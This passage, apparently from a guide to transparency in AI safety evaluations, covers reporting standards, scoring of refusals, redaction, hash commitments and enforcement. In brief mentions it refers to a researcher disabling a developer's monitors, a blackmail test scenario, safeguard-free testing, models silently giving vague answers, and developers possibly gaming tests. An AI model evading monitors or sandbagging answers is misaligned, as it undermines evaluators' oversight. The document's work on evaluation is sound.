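Few readers will open thousands of transcripts, so the main report also has to describe the test well. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, then proposed a standard for these descriptions in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It covers tests of whether a model knows enough to help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though most of it would also suit tests for other dangers. On each item in the standard, a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a full point for including the extra detail.

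| Item | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | | |
| Capability tested | The ability, the kind of attacker and the type of weapon | Why the test suits that threat, and its main limits |
| Meaning of the score | Whether it could be strong evidence of danger or safety | Which scores would show either, and whether the testers chose them beforehand |
| Example | One question and answer, with dangerous parts removed | Whether it is typical of the test |
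| **Test and scoring** | | |
| Size | Number of questions | How the testers chose them from any longer test |
| Format | Multiple choice, short answer or other | Unusual scoring, and changes to the designer's method |
| Answer key | Who wrote it | How they checked it and handled ambiguous questions |
| Human graders | Qualifications and employers | Number, and how the testers recruited them |
| Human grading | Instructions, and whether graders knew whose answer they were marking | Graders per answer, and how they settled disputes |
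| Human agreement | Whether it was high | A statistic |
| AI grader | The underlying model | Any modifications |
| AI grading | The scoring rules and instructions | An example prompt, and how the testers combined repeated gradings |
| Check on AI grader | Whether anyone compared it with people or another AI grader | How well they agreed, or why nobody checked |
| **Elicitation** | | |
| Model version | Which versions the testers used, and whether one was the released version | If not, how its abilities differ from the released version's |
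| Safeguards | Which were on, and whether the testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, and how far refusals affected the score |
| Methods | Prompts, tools and sampling | Full detail, including limits on time and text |
| **Model's results** | | |
| Main scores | The most suitable figures, such as the average or maximum | Why the testers chose them |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error | Number of runs |
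| Other conditions | Results with different tools or safeguards, or a statement that there are none | Exact figures, or the reason for having none |
| **Comparison** | | |
| People tested | Number and qualifications | How the testers recruited them |
| Their scores | The main figures | Margins of error, and differences from the model's test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and tools | Incentives, and time they actually spent |
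| If no people | Why not | Details supporting the reason |
| Alternative | Another point of comparison | Why it is valid, and its uncertainties |
| **Interpretation** | | |
| Conclusion | The level of risk, and what the developer did about it | How much each test and any other evidence counted |
| Contrary evidence | What results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance |
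| Forecast | How performance may improve within months | The reasoning, and when a model may reach the next threshold |
| Time to think | Some indication of how long staff had before release | A rough figure |
| Disagreement | Whether any arose, or any notable uncertainty | A short description |

No test has to meet all 28 items because some apply only to certain kinds of test, such as those with human graders or those with AI graders. A developer gets credit only for details in the report itself, not for those that appear only in the paper that introduced the test. A developer may leave out sensitive details without losing credit if an outside body confirms that it has seen them.

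STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, so a bad test with a thorough description can score full marks, but the description at least lets readers discover that the test is bad.

### How three developers measured up

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-described test in each of the o3 and Claude reports met 11 at least partly, and the best-described test in the Gemini report met five.

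No report gave an example question from any of these tests, described the elicitation in full, or stated which results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether these covered facts that anyone could look up or the planning of an attack. Publishing one question with the pathogen's name blacked out would have made this much clearer.

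A small omission can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one right answer from a list. The test's designers recommend a harder version, in which the model must find all the right answers. When they ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The version OpenAI used may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI did state which version it had used, and the designers published their recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so this is more a lesson for later reports than a fault in that one.

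The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have equalled them on the others. The virology comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM, so they had a stake in showing that it was useful. They sent their marks to the three companies for comment before publishing, and released their reasons for each mark. The reports predate the standard and describe models that are now old. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was generally improving, and someone should repeat the comparison on 2026 system cards.

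### Results before and after safeguards

One of STREAM's items concerns the safeguards in place during a test. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block them. A test with these safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get from the model, while a test with them off is a guide to what a determined attacker might get by tricking, retraining or stealing it.

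Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report both, because the right decision depends on the combination:

| | With safeguards, the model refuses | With safeguards, the model still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, it lacks the dangerous ability | Probably safe to release, even for anyone to download | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
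| Without safeguards, it has the dangerous ability | May be safe to offer through the developer's own service, but not for download | Unsafe to release until the safeguards improve |

Readers cannot tell the top row from the bottom if a developer publishes only the result with safeguards on, or the left column from the right if it publishes only the result without them.

Bowen and colleagues found that published reports rarely gave test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI's report on o1 was the best, with separate scores for the two versions. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, although customers could retrain the model, which might remove them. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not explain how often it still refused. Meta described some hacking tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing.

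Testing a version without safeguards can understate the worst case, because training a model to stop refusing can make it less capable in other ways. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. The developer should report both scores and the number of refusals in each version, and treat the higher score as the better guide to what the model can do.

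### Preparing a release

Most of the work is easy if the evaluator plans for it before the first run, and very hard afterwards.

1. Save every run as it happens, including tool calls, error messages and whatever reasoning the developer lets the evaluator see. Give each run a number, and use it in both the transcript and the table of scores.
2. Have the software record the set-up of each run. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) suggests logging the exact model name, the access route, the dates, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the level of reasoning effort, the tools, the number of repetitions and the grading model.
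3. Package the prompts, the code, the scoring rules, the grader's instructions, the item-level scores and the transcripts. Add the versions that were tried and dropped, with their results.
4. Remove personal data and passwords, and keep the untouched originals somewhere secure.
5. Ask someone outside the team to recalculate the headline figure from the item-level scores and to repeat a few runs. If they have to ask how, the instructions are incomplete.
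6. Publish the package under a version number. Put corrections in a new version and leave the old one online. *Evaluation Cards* also asks for the results in a form that software can read, and for a note of where the current version is.

Recording the exact model matters because many researchers test one product and write about another, or name only a family such as "GPT-4". *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited 18,311 papers that evaluated AI models and could match the main model to a standard capability score in only 68.4% of them. Some of the rest may have used models that nobody had scored. The *Half-Lives* paper also proposes adding a note when a journal accepts a paper, listing the models released since the last run, so readers can see how old the evidence is.

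Personal data is a smaller problem here than in medicine because most of the people in a safety test are invented, but real data can still get in. An agent with internet access may copy a real person's details from a web page, testers may leave their own names in file paths, and some studies start from real users' conversations. A program can find email addresses, phone numbers and access keys. A person should then check at least a random sample of the transcripts for names and recognisable life stories. Replacing a name with the same label throughout, such as "Person 3", is better than deleting it because readers can still follow who did what. The evaluator should run the grader again on the edited transcripts to check that the edits have not changed any scores.

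If the whole set is too large or too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can release part of it. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests a small, partly random subset with transcripts. Random selection matters because transcripts the evaluator picks as "illustrative" will usually be the most dramatic or the most flattering.

Larkfield, the invented evaluator from earlier, might put this note at the top of its release on Osprey 2:

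> This package contains all 1,000 registered runs of Osprey 2, version 0417, from 4 to 8 May 2026. Calder AI gave us access through its test service, with safeguards off. The transcripts do not include the model's reasoning, which we could not see. We repeated six runs that failed because the connection dropped, and put the incomplete transcripts in a separate folder. We also include all 14 wordings we tried on Osprey 1, with their results. We replaced the names of two testers and one access key. Calder required us to cut instructions for an attack from three transcripts, and we have marked each cut. Calder has since released version 0502, which we have not tested.

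### Telling failure from refusal

Many evaluators can use a model only through the developer's commercial service, and they may not know how that service handles their questions. A filter may block a question before it reaches the model, or the service may pass it to a weaker model. A model can also give a deliberately vague answer with no indication that it is refusing. Evaluators can mistake any of these for a gap in the model's knowledge.

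In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam's developer judged that the model had only a limited effect on the risk from biological weapons. For one of its four tests of biological knowledge, the developer used another AI model to identify refusals and reported accuracy both with and without them. For the other three, including the virology test, it counted refusals as wrong, along with any answer that wasn't exactly right. A low score on those three could result from either a lack of knowledge or refusals.

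The remedy is to report three counts instead of one. Suppose a model gets 90 of 200 questions right, gets 60 wrong and refuses 50:

| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 90 ÷ 200 = 45% |
| Leave them out | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% |
| Assume the model knew every answer | 140 ÷ 200 = 70% |

The right figure for an ordinary user's experience is 45%, but the figure for the model's knowledge lies somewhere between 45% and 70%. The middle figure is reliable only if the refused questions were no easier or harder than the rest, and a model may well refuse the ones closest to real weapons.

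When refusals are hidden, an evaluator can write a harmless version of each dangerous question, in the same format and of similar difficulty. If the model does well on the harmless versions and badly on the originals, a safeguard is a likely explanation. The evaluator can also repeat a few fixed questions every day, since a sudden change in the answers suggests that the developer has altered the service. Neither check is conclusive. The best solution is for the developer to disclose which safeguards were active and mark every response they affected. An evaluator can request this in the access agreement. If the developer declines, the evaluator should describe the result as a test of the service on those dates and draw no conclusion about the underlying model's abilities.

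Cut-off answers cause similar confusion. When Lynch and colleagues allowed Claude Opus 4.8 only 10,000 tokens per grading, many gradings ended before it gave a label, and its measured error rate was 50.0%. With 32,000 tokens, almost all finished, and the error rate rose to 74.4%. Evaluators should count unfinished runs separately as well.

Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun the test, and the saved transcripts become the only evidence of what the model did. Another team can still apply a new scoring rule to the old answers, or replace an AI grader that turns out to be unreliable, but it cannot try a different prompt. An evaluator who learns that a model is about to be withdrawn should use the remaining time to repeat the most important runs and test the variations that critics are most likely to ask for. If the model can be downloaded, the evaluator should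 keep a copy of the exact files where the licence allows it.

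## Withholding hazardous or proprietary material without losing credibility

An evaluator who has saved every transcript still has to decide which ones to publish. Some may contain instructions for an attack, and others would spoil the test or reveal a developer's secrets. Withholding them is often right, but readers then have to rely on someone with a stake in the results, who can call material "sensitive" because it is embarrassing. Asking what specific harm publication would cause, and for how long, helps tell the two apart.

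### Five grounds for withholding

The strongest reason to withhold material is that it would help an attacker. Nobody can take back the answers to a test of biological weapons knowledge, or a working attack on unfixed software, once they are online. But if an evaluator publishes nothing, readers can't judge the test, and defenders don't learn what to protect. The number of questions, the graders' qualifications and the model's scores would rarely help anyone build a weapon, so the evaluator can usually publish them. Some material stays dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen, but a software attack loses most of its value once users have installed a fix, so the evaluator should set a date for reconsidering whether to withhold it.

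Evaluators also withhold questions to keep them out of training data, because a model that has seen a question and its answer online may score well from memory. In the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute, a member of this international network of government evaluators, advises anyone who tests AI models to publish only part of a test. The evaluator can then compare a model's scores on the two parts. Suppose a model gets 80% of 200 published questions right but only 60% of 100 withheld ones. If the evaluator split the questions at random, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so the model has probably seen the published ones.

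How much to withhold is still disputed. Developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the AAIMES Network thinks that only withholding a large share gives much protection. But if the evaluator publishes no questions, nobody can find the ones with wrong answers, and the evaluator can use the fear of leaks as an excuse to hide a bad test. Leaks no longer matter once the evaluator retires the test, so it should then publish everything that isn't dangerous for another reason.

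Evaluators have good reason to edit real people's conversations to protect their privacy, and sometimes to withhold them completely, because a life story can identify someone without a name. Readers cannot check how the evaluator classified withheld conversations, though counts for each category and a few invented examples would help. Privacy does not justify withholding a conversation with a fictional person, such as Kyle in Anthropic's blackmail test.

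Trade secrecy is the easiest reason for withholding material to abuse, because almost any fact about a model could interest a rival. A developer that had to publish its architecture and training methods would give away years of work, and would probably stop giving evaluators access. If it publishes nothing about training, readers can't judge whether the model passed a test because it had been trained on similar material. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out two less respectable motives for secrecy. A developer may hide its training data to protect itself from copyright claims, and it may be vague about model versions so that it can submit one for testing and sell another. An arbitrary version number would let readers check that the two were the same without revealing anything about the design.

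The last reason for withholding material is to protect the developer's own security. A full account of how a company guards its model files, or of how METR's researcher disabled Anthropic's monitors, would be useful to a thief, and a later model might learn from it how to evade the monitors. But security failures are also among the findings a company least wants to publish. An evaluator can usually report that a safeguard failed, how long it took to defeat and whether the company has fixed it, without describing the method. The evaluator should withhold the details while the flaw remains open, but usually needn't if the company fixed it last year.

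### California's rule on redactions

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish certain safety documents, including a report with each new model. A developer may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of any redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

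The duty to keep the original is the most valuable part, because a developer knows that someone may eventually compare it with the redacted version. However, the clause doesn't name anyone entitled to make that comparison, and it doesn't expressly require the developer to state how much it cut. It also covers only material removed from a document, so a developer that never mentions a test doesn't have to justify leaving it out.

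### Redaction notes and harmless examples

The easiest way to preserve credibility is to include a note explaining why each cut was made and how much was removed. Knowing how much was removed lets readers work out how much the missing material could matter. For example, if an evaluator publishes 180 of 200 results, and the model failed in nine of those, readers can calculate that the failure rate across all 200 is between 4.5% and 14.5%. They couldn't calculate this from a note that only reads "Some results have been removed."

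Larkfield, the invented evaluator from earlier specimens, might explain the cuts in its Osprey 2 transcripts like this:

> We cut 41 lines from three of the 1,000 transcripts because they describe a working attack on software that its maker has not yet fixed. A black bar marks each cut and shows its length. We counted all three runs as misbehaviour, and readers can confirm this from the lines that remain. Calder AI required these cuts, and we agree with them. We will restore the lines within 30 days of a fix and keep the full transcripts until at least June 2031.

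Readers still have to trust Larkfield about what the 41 withheld lines contain, but they can check the rest, and they will notice if Larkfield never restores the missing lines.

When the withheld material is a set of questions, the evaluator can publish a harmless stand-in in the same format. Someone testing whether a model can troubleshoot failed lab work on a dangerous microbe might publish a question about a failed batch of brewer's yeast. The AAIMES Network suggests adding an account of how the evaluator built and checked the test. But the evaluator chooses the stand-in, and can pick one that makes the test look harder or more realistic than it is. A better method is to draw ten of the real questions at random, write a stand-in for each, and report the model's scores on both sets. If the scores are far apart, the stand-ins may be a poor guide to the real questions.

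### Controlled access

Controlled access lets approved people examine the material itself under set conditions. Two examples in medicine are Yale University's Open Data Access (YODA) Project and Vivli, a non-profit repository. To request the records of a clinical trial, a researcher submits a research question and an analysis plan, and signs a data use agreement. If the request is approved, the researcher usually works on a secure server and can take away results but not patients' records.

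At YODA, the company that ran the trial does not decide who can see the data. AI developers should copy this feature first, because a developer that chooses who sees its withheld material can turn away critics. The access must also be practical to use. The Study 329 team spent 1,000 hours working through a remote viewer, but few volunteers would do that for an AI model that may be obsolete within months.

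A repository of hazardous transcripts from AI tests has to vet readers as well as their proposals, because a reader could memorise one dangerous instruction and leave with it. A clinical researcher who remembers one patient's blood pressure can't do much harm with it. Many researchers also use AI to read transcripts in bulk, and pasting secret test questions into a commercial chatbot sends them to a developer. The repository would therefore need to supply a model that runs on its own server.

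The AAIMES Network distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments, can receive more sensitive details under controls. The developer may need a full account of the weaknesses to fix them. This is sensible, but it can make the developer, which has the most to hide, the best-informed reader. An evaluator can reduce that problem by sending a trusted body everything it sends the developer.

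### Blind tests

An evaluator can also keep its test questions private and run the model on them itself. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched one such programme, AI Technology Evaluation. NIST (2026) describes it as a sequestered testbed, where volunteers can have their models tested on data the developers have never seen.

The first three tasks in NIST's AI model evaluation programme involve images or video from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, so it is not yet a safety programme. Researchers can contribute data for NIST to test leading models on, and developers can submit models to see how they compare with others. NIST warned that results on so few tasks may not predict performance elsewhere, and that a published result is not a government endorsement.

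The same design could work for tests of dangerous abilities, where both leaks and hazards are a concern. It stops a developer from training on the questions, but a voluntary scheme lets the developer enter only the models it expects to do well. The questions also stay secret only if the model runs somewhere its developer can't record them.

### An outside reader who sees everything

If even approved researchers shouldn't see the material, one outside reader can examine all of it and publish a conclusion. The reader helps most by answering narrow questions: whether the withheld material supports the published claim, whether each stated reason for a cut is genuine, and whether seeing the cuts would change a reasonable person's mind about the result.

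The value of the answers depends on how much the outsider saw and how much they had to take on the company's word. Two papers from January 2026 propose scales for these two factors. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for evaluators of dangerous abilities, and *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance for audits of whole companies.

| Level | What it involves | Suggested use |
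|---|---|---|
| **Access** | | |
| AL1 | Sending prompts and reading the answers, with minimal information about the model | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | A partial view of the model's internals, with substantial information | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | A full view of the internals and the ability to retrain the model, with comprehensive information | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |
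| **Assurance** | | |
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, still relying heavily on what the company supplies | A starting point for leading AI developers generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Fewer assumptions still; at AAL-4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

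The two scales are easy to confuse. An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model but know nothing about a more capable model the company uses internally, so the evaluator's report would give little assurance about the company as a whole.

Deeper access carries its own risks. Even at AL2, an evaluator may see the probability a model gives each possible next word, which researchers have used to work out details of a model's size and structure. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file opened and supervised reading rooms. Their scale treats the length of access separately, with options from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

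*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. It also recommends that each conclusion list its assumptions and lapse when one stops being true, for example because the company has changed the model. Several of its authors work for organisations that would do such audits, so they have an interest in the idea. Still, assurance-level labels such as AAL-1 would be useful to readers. "No serious problems found, AAL-1" means that the auditors didn't rule out that the company had misled them, which readers of most summaries have to work out for themselves.

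### A hash commitment, step by step

With a hash commitment, an evaluator can keep a file secret and later prove that it hasn't changed the file. It publishes a fingerprint of the file now and reveals the file later, so readers can check that the two match. The fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from the file by a hash function. A common hash function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so even a tiny change is obvious.

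Suppose Larkfield has written 200 secret scenarios for testing Calder AI's next model, Osprey 3.

1. Larkfield puts the scenarios, the scoring instructions and its analysis plan into one archive file.
2. It has a computer generate a salt, which is a long random string, and adds this to the archive.
3. It runs SHA-256 on the archive and copies the fingerprint.
4. Before Calder grants access to the model, Larkfield posts the fingerprint on a public registry, such as the OSF, with a sentence describing the file. Larkfield must not be able to alter the date.
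5. It stores the exact archive in two places. Unpacking and repacking the files can change the fingerprint, because archives often record dates.
6. After the study, it publishes the archive or, if the contents are dangerous, shows it to an auditor. Either way, the person who receives it can recompute the fingerprint in seconds and compare the two.

The salt protects secrets that are short enough to guess. An answer key to 20 four-option multiple-choice questions has 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible versions. A good graphics card can compute all their fingerprints within minutes and find the one that matches. With a random 256-bit salt in the file, an attacker would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible.

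If the fingerprints match, Larkfield has not changed a character of the plan or the scenarios since it posted the fingerprint. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. But a match does not rule out other commitments. Larkfield could prepare 11 copies of the plan with pass marks from zero to ten incidents, post all 11 fingerprints, and later release only the copy that gives the conclusion it wants. Outsiders couldn't tell that the files were alternatives, because the fingerprints look like random characters.

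Larkfield's best defence is to keep a single numbered list of its commitments and promise to open every one, to the public or an auditor, by a fixed date. An unopened commitment would then be as conspicuous as a registered drug trial that never reported its results. Larkfield could still post some commitments under another name, so the list makes cheating harder but not impossible. A match also doesn't prove that Larkfield ran the scenarios in the file, or that Calder had never seen them. An auditor can check the first by comparing the file with the transcripts, but the second is harder to check.

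With a single fingerprint, Larkfield must also reveal either all the scenarios or none. If it instead fingerprints each scenario separately, each with its own salt, an auditor can draw some at random after the commitment and inspect only those. If 20 of the 200 scenarios are faulty, a random sample of 10 has about a 66% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 30 has about a 97% chance. With the larger sample, the other 170 scenarios stay secret and can be used again.

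### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Most of these methods protect material from the public. During the test itself, the developer and the evaluator also have things to hide from each other. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Write P_M for what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M for what the owner needs to know, and P_E and R_E for the same things on the evaluator's side. There is a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps contain something:

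P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need to know how the developer trained the model, which is a trade secret. The developer may need to check that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, but the obvious way to do that is to watch what the evaluator types, which reveals the test.

At present an evaluator usually has to send its questions through the developer's own service, and it has no clear way to verify a developer's promise not to keep them. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore used a "semi-private" set of questions when they tested OpenAI's o3 and kept their fully private set away from it. Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to Volkswagen's emissions cheating, in which software in the cars recognised the official test and reduced emissions only while it ran. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect the test, because it usually knows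 when an evaluator is testing its model.

One argument for letting a developer watch an outside evaluation of its model is that it could then help the evaluators. Anthropic once wrote that it could have helped METR's predecessor find more worrying behaviour in one of its models if it had known more about the group's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information. If the developer doesn't watch, evaluators may spend time rediscovering what it already knows, but Bucknall and colleagues think the independence may be worth it.

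The simplest solution is a neutral intermediary who can see both the model and the test and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control and both sides have to trust the same person. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer chip, could replace the intermediary. In an early demonstration, the evaluator could run only a standard set of questions, yet still learned the model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties have to be online at the same time.

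Another tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each answer came from it. Such proofs could show that customers are using the same model an evaluator tested, without exposing its internals. They wouldn't show that the model is safe, and on their own they don't hide the evaluator's questions from the provider.

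In March 2026, Google disclosed that its researchers had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break a widely used form of encryption. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the company consulted the US government and published a zero-knowledge proof so that others could verify the claim without getting a "roadmap for bad actors".

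Within about two weeks, the security firm Trail of Bits had forged a better result. The firm's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that bugs in Google's code let it produce a valid-looking proof of a false claim. One forgery showed an algorithm that used none of a certain basic operation, which was impossible. Google fixed the code, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that the algorithm itself did not stay secret for long. Announcing that a better method exists can make it easier to find, because rivals then know the search is worthwhile. Even so, outsiders could examine Google's proof and discover what was wrong with it, which they could not have done with a bare assurance.

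### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said, without supporting evidence, that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose.

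The risk of helping attackers is a very strong reason to withhold details here, because many organisations will keep using the old algorithms for years. The companies also had some official support. Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had told journalists that there was a new and "valid" discovery. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

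The public can reasonably conclude that the weaknesses are real. Two rival companies publicly backed the claim, and a government agency with serious expertise vouched for it. The companies also moved up their own switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they probably would not have done without good reason. But these sources are less independent than they seem. The US National Security Agency (NSA) learned of the discoveries from AI companies, and the British agency learned of them from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that somebody checked the mathematics, but Martin's account does not make clear whether the British agency did.

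The public cannot tell how serious the weaknesses are. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The amount needed might be a week in a large data centre or more computers than exist. Without dates, outsiders cannot check the companies' claims that they made their discoveries separately and reported them promptly.

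The parties also have interests that readers should consider. Anthropic went public on 19 November, sixteen days before the statement, according to a photo caption in ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). News of what its unreleased models can do might impress investors, but it might also bring stricter regulation. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own reason to keep a new method secret. There is no sign that either interest changed what the companies announced.

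Secrecy has so far prevented outsiders from discussing and judging the December findings as they did the results Anthropic published the same year. In July, Anthropic released two attacks on encryption methods, both found by its Claude Mythos model. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discussed them the next day in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the newer standards, which independent cryptographers judged impractical, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

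Ordinary organisations can act without the details because the advice is to move to the newer standards, which they should have been doing anyway. Britain did not change its timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. The announcement is much weaker as evidence of what unreleased AI models can do, because judging that requires knowing how large the weaknesses are and how much human researchers contributed.

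If each company had posted a cryptographic hash of its findings when it made them, outsiders could eventually confirm who had found what, and when, and the hashes would not help attackers in the meantime. The December weaknesses probably don't rule this out, because one of the unaffected US standards relies on hash functions such as SHA-256. The companies can still publish hashes of their full technical reports, then release the reports once the old algorithms are out of use.

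## Who can require these practices and check them

A hash commitment proves something only if someone later asks to see the file. Registered plans and disclosure statements also depend on someone checking them, as experience with unchecked ones in medicine has shown.

### A law without fines

The 2007 US law generally gives sponsors a year to post a trial's summary results. Regulators took a decade to clarify which trials it covered, and the first results under the clarified rules were due in January 2018. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them and, counting late postings, for only 63.8%. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

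The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have fined sponsors $10,000 or more a day for each trial with overdue results. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have raised over $4 billion, but they found no fines. The agency had told them in 2018 that its goal was voluntary compliance, and that was still its approach in 2026. On 30 March, the FDA (2026) sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Its own analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covered. The figure in 2019 was 36.2%, although the two analyses selected trials differently.

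Companies obeyed the law more often than universities did, with odds of posting results on time about three times those of other non-government sponsors. The US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31.4% on time. Sponsors that ran many trials also did far better than those that ran few, presumably because they had staff for the paperwork. But once a deadline had passed, a company's trial was more likely than others to stay unreported. A reminder may be enough for a university that has lost track of its trials, but a company that has a compliance department and still hasn't posted a result may not want to, and will probably need more pressure.

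### What changed sponsors' behaviour

Journals got quick results in 2005, when the ICMJE began refusing unregistered trials. Bhatt (2008) reports in *Registration of clinical trials* that drug companies and researchers had resisted at first because they feared extra work and less competition, but that the response was then "overwhelming". In one Japanese registry, registrations peaked around September 2005, the deadline for trials already under way, then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. Some fall was inevitable because part of the peak was a backlog.

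Not every journal adopted the rule, and some that did failed to enforce it. Dechartres and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials in ten leading medical journals were unregistered. Registration also didn't guarantee that a paper matched the registry. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared late-stage trials in leading journals with their registry results and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of them. Some of these discrepancies may have been trivial, but editors could have caught them by checking the papers against the registry.

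Funders can get most of their projects published if they follow each one to the end. *Avoiding waste of research resource* (Turner, Wright and colleagues, 2013) found that 582 of 628 projects (92.7%) from one British health research programme had published a full report in the programme's own journal. *Time to publication for NIHR HTA programme-funded studies* (Chinnery, Young and colleagues, 2013) quotes a publication rate of 68% for trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. A journal that expects the report probably helps. However, both teams worked for the British funder, and the comparison mixes different kinds of research.

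The most striking improvement came from politicians and a public website. In January 2019 the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to more than 50 British universities and other public bodies. The chair told them to post their missing results on the European trial register by summer, and warned that persistent offenders would have to explain themselves at a public hearing. The EU Trials Tracker website already listed each sponsor's overdue results.

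Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022), in *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*, followed 20 universities. The average share of due results that a university had posted rose from 29% in October 2018 to 91% in June 2021. This average counts each university equally, whether it had one due trial or 61. Pooling all the trials gives a smaller but still impressive rise, from 51% to 93%.

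The universities mostly did only what the letter asked. In October 2020, about 90% of the trials that 30 British universities had listed on the American registry and whose results were due still had no results there, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. US law covered only four of those trials. The same universities did little about trials the letter didn't mention, which is good evidence that the letter worked. It also suggests that anyone writing a rule for AI should expect developers to do what the rule specifies and little else.

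The committee managed this without fining anyone, but it relied on a register that listed the trials and their end dates. Nobody could build the same tracker for AI safety today, because developers do not register their tests and outsiders cannot count the unreported ones. Outsiders could still track public information, such as whether each new model came with a system card and whether promised transcripts were published.

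### What each enforcer controls in AI safety

| Enforcer | Its leverage | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Journals and conferences | Acceptance of papers | System cards, blog posts and preprints |
| Funders | Grants | Tests that developers pay for themselves |
| Developers | Access to unreleased models, and approval of their own staff's publications | Other developers, and outsiders who test public models |
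| Evaluators acting together | Refusing work on bad terms | Tests done in-house or by an evaluator who accepts those terms |
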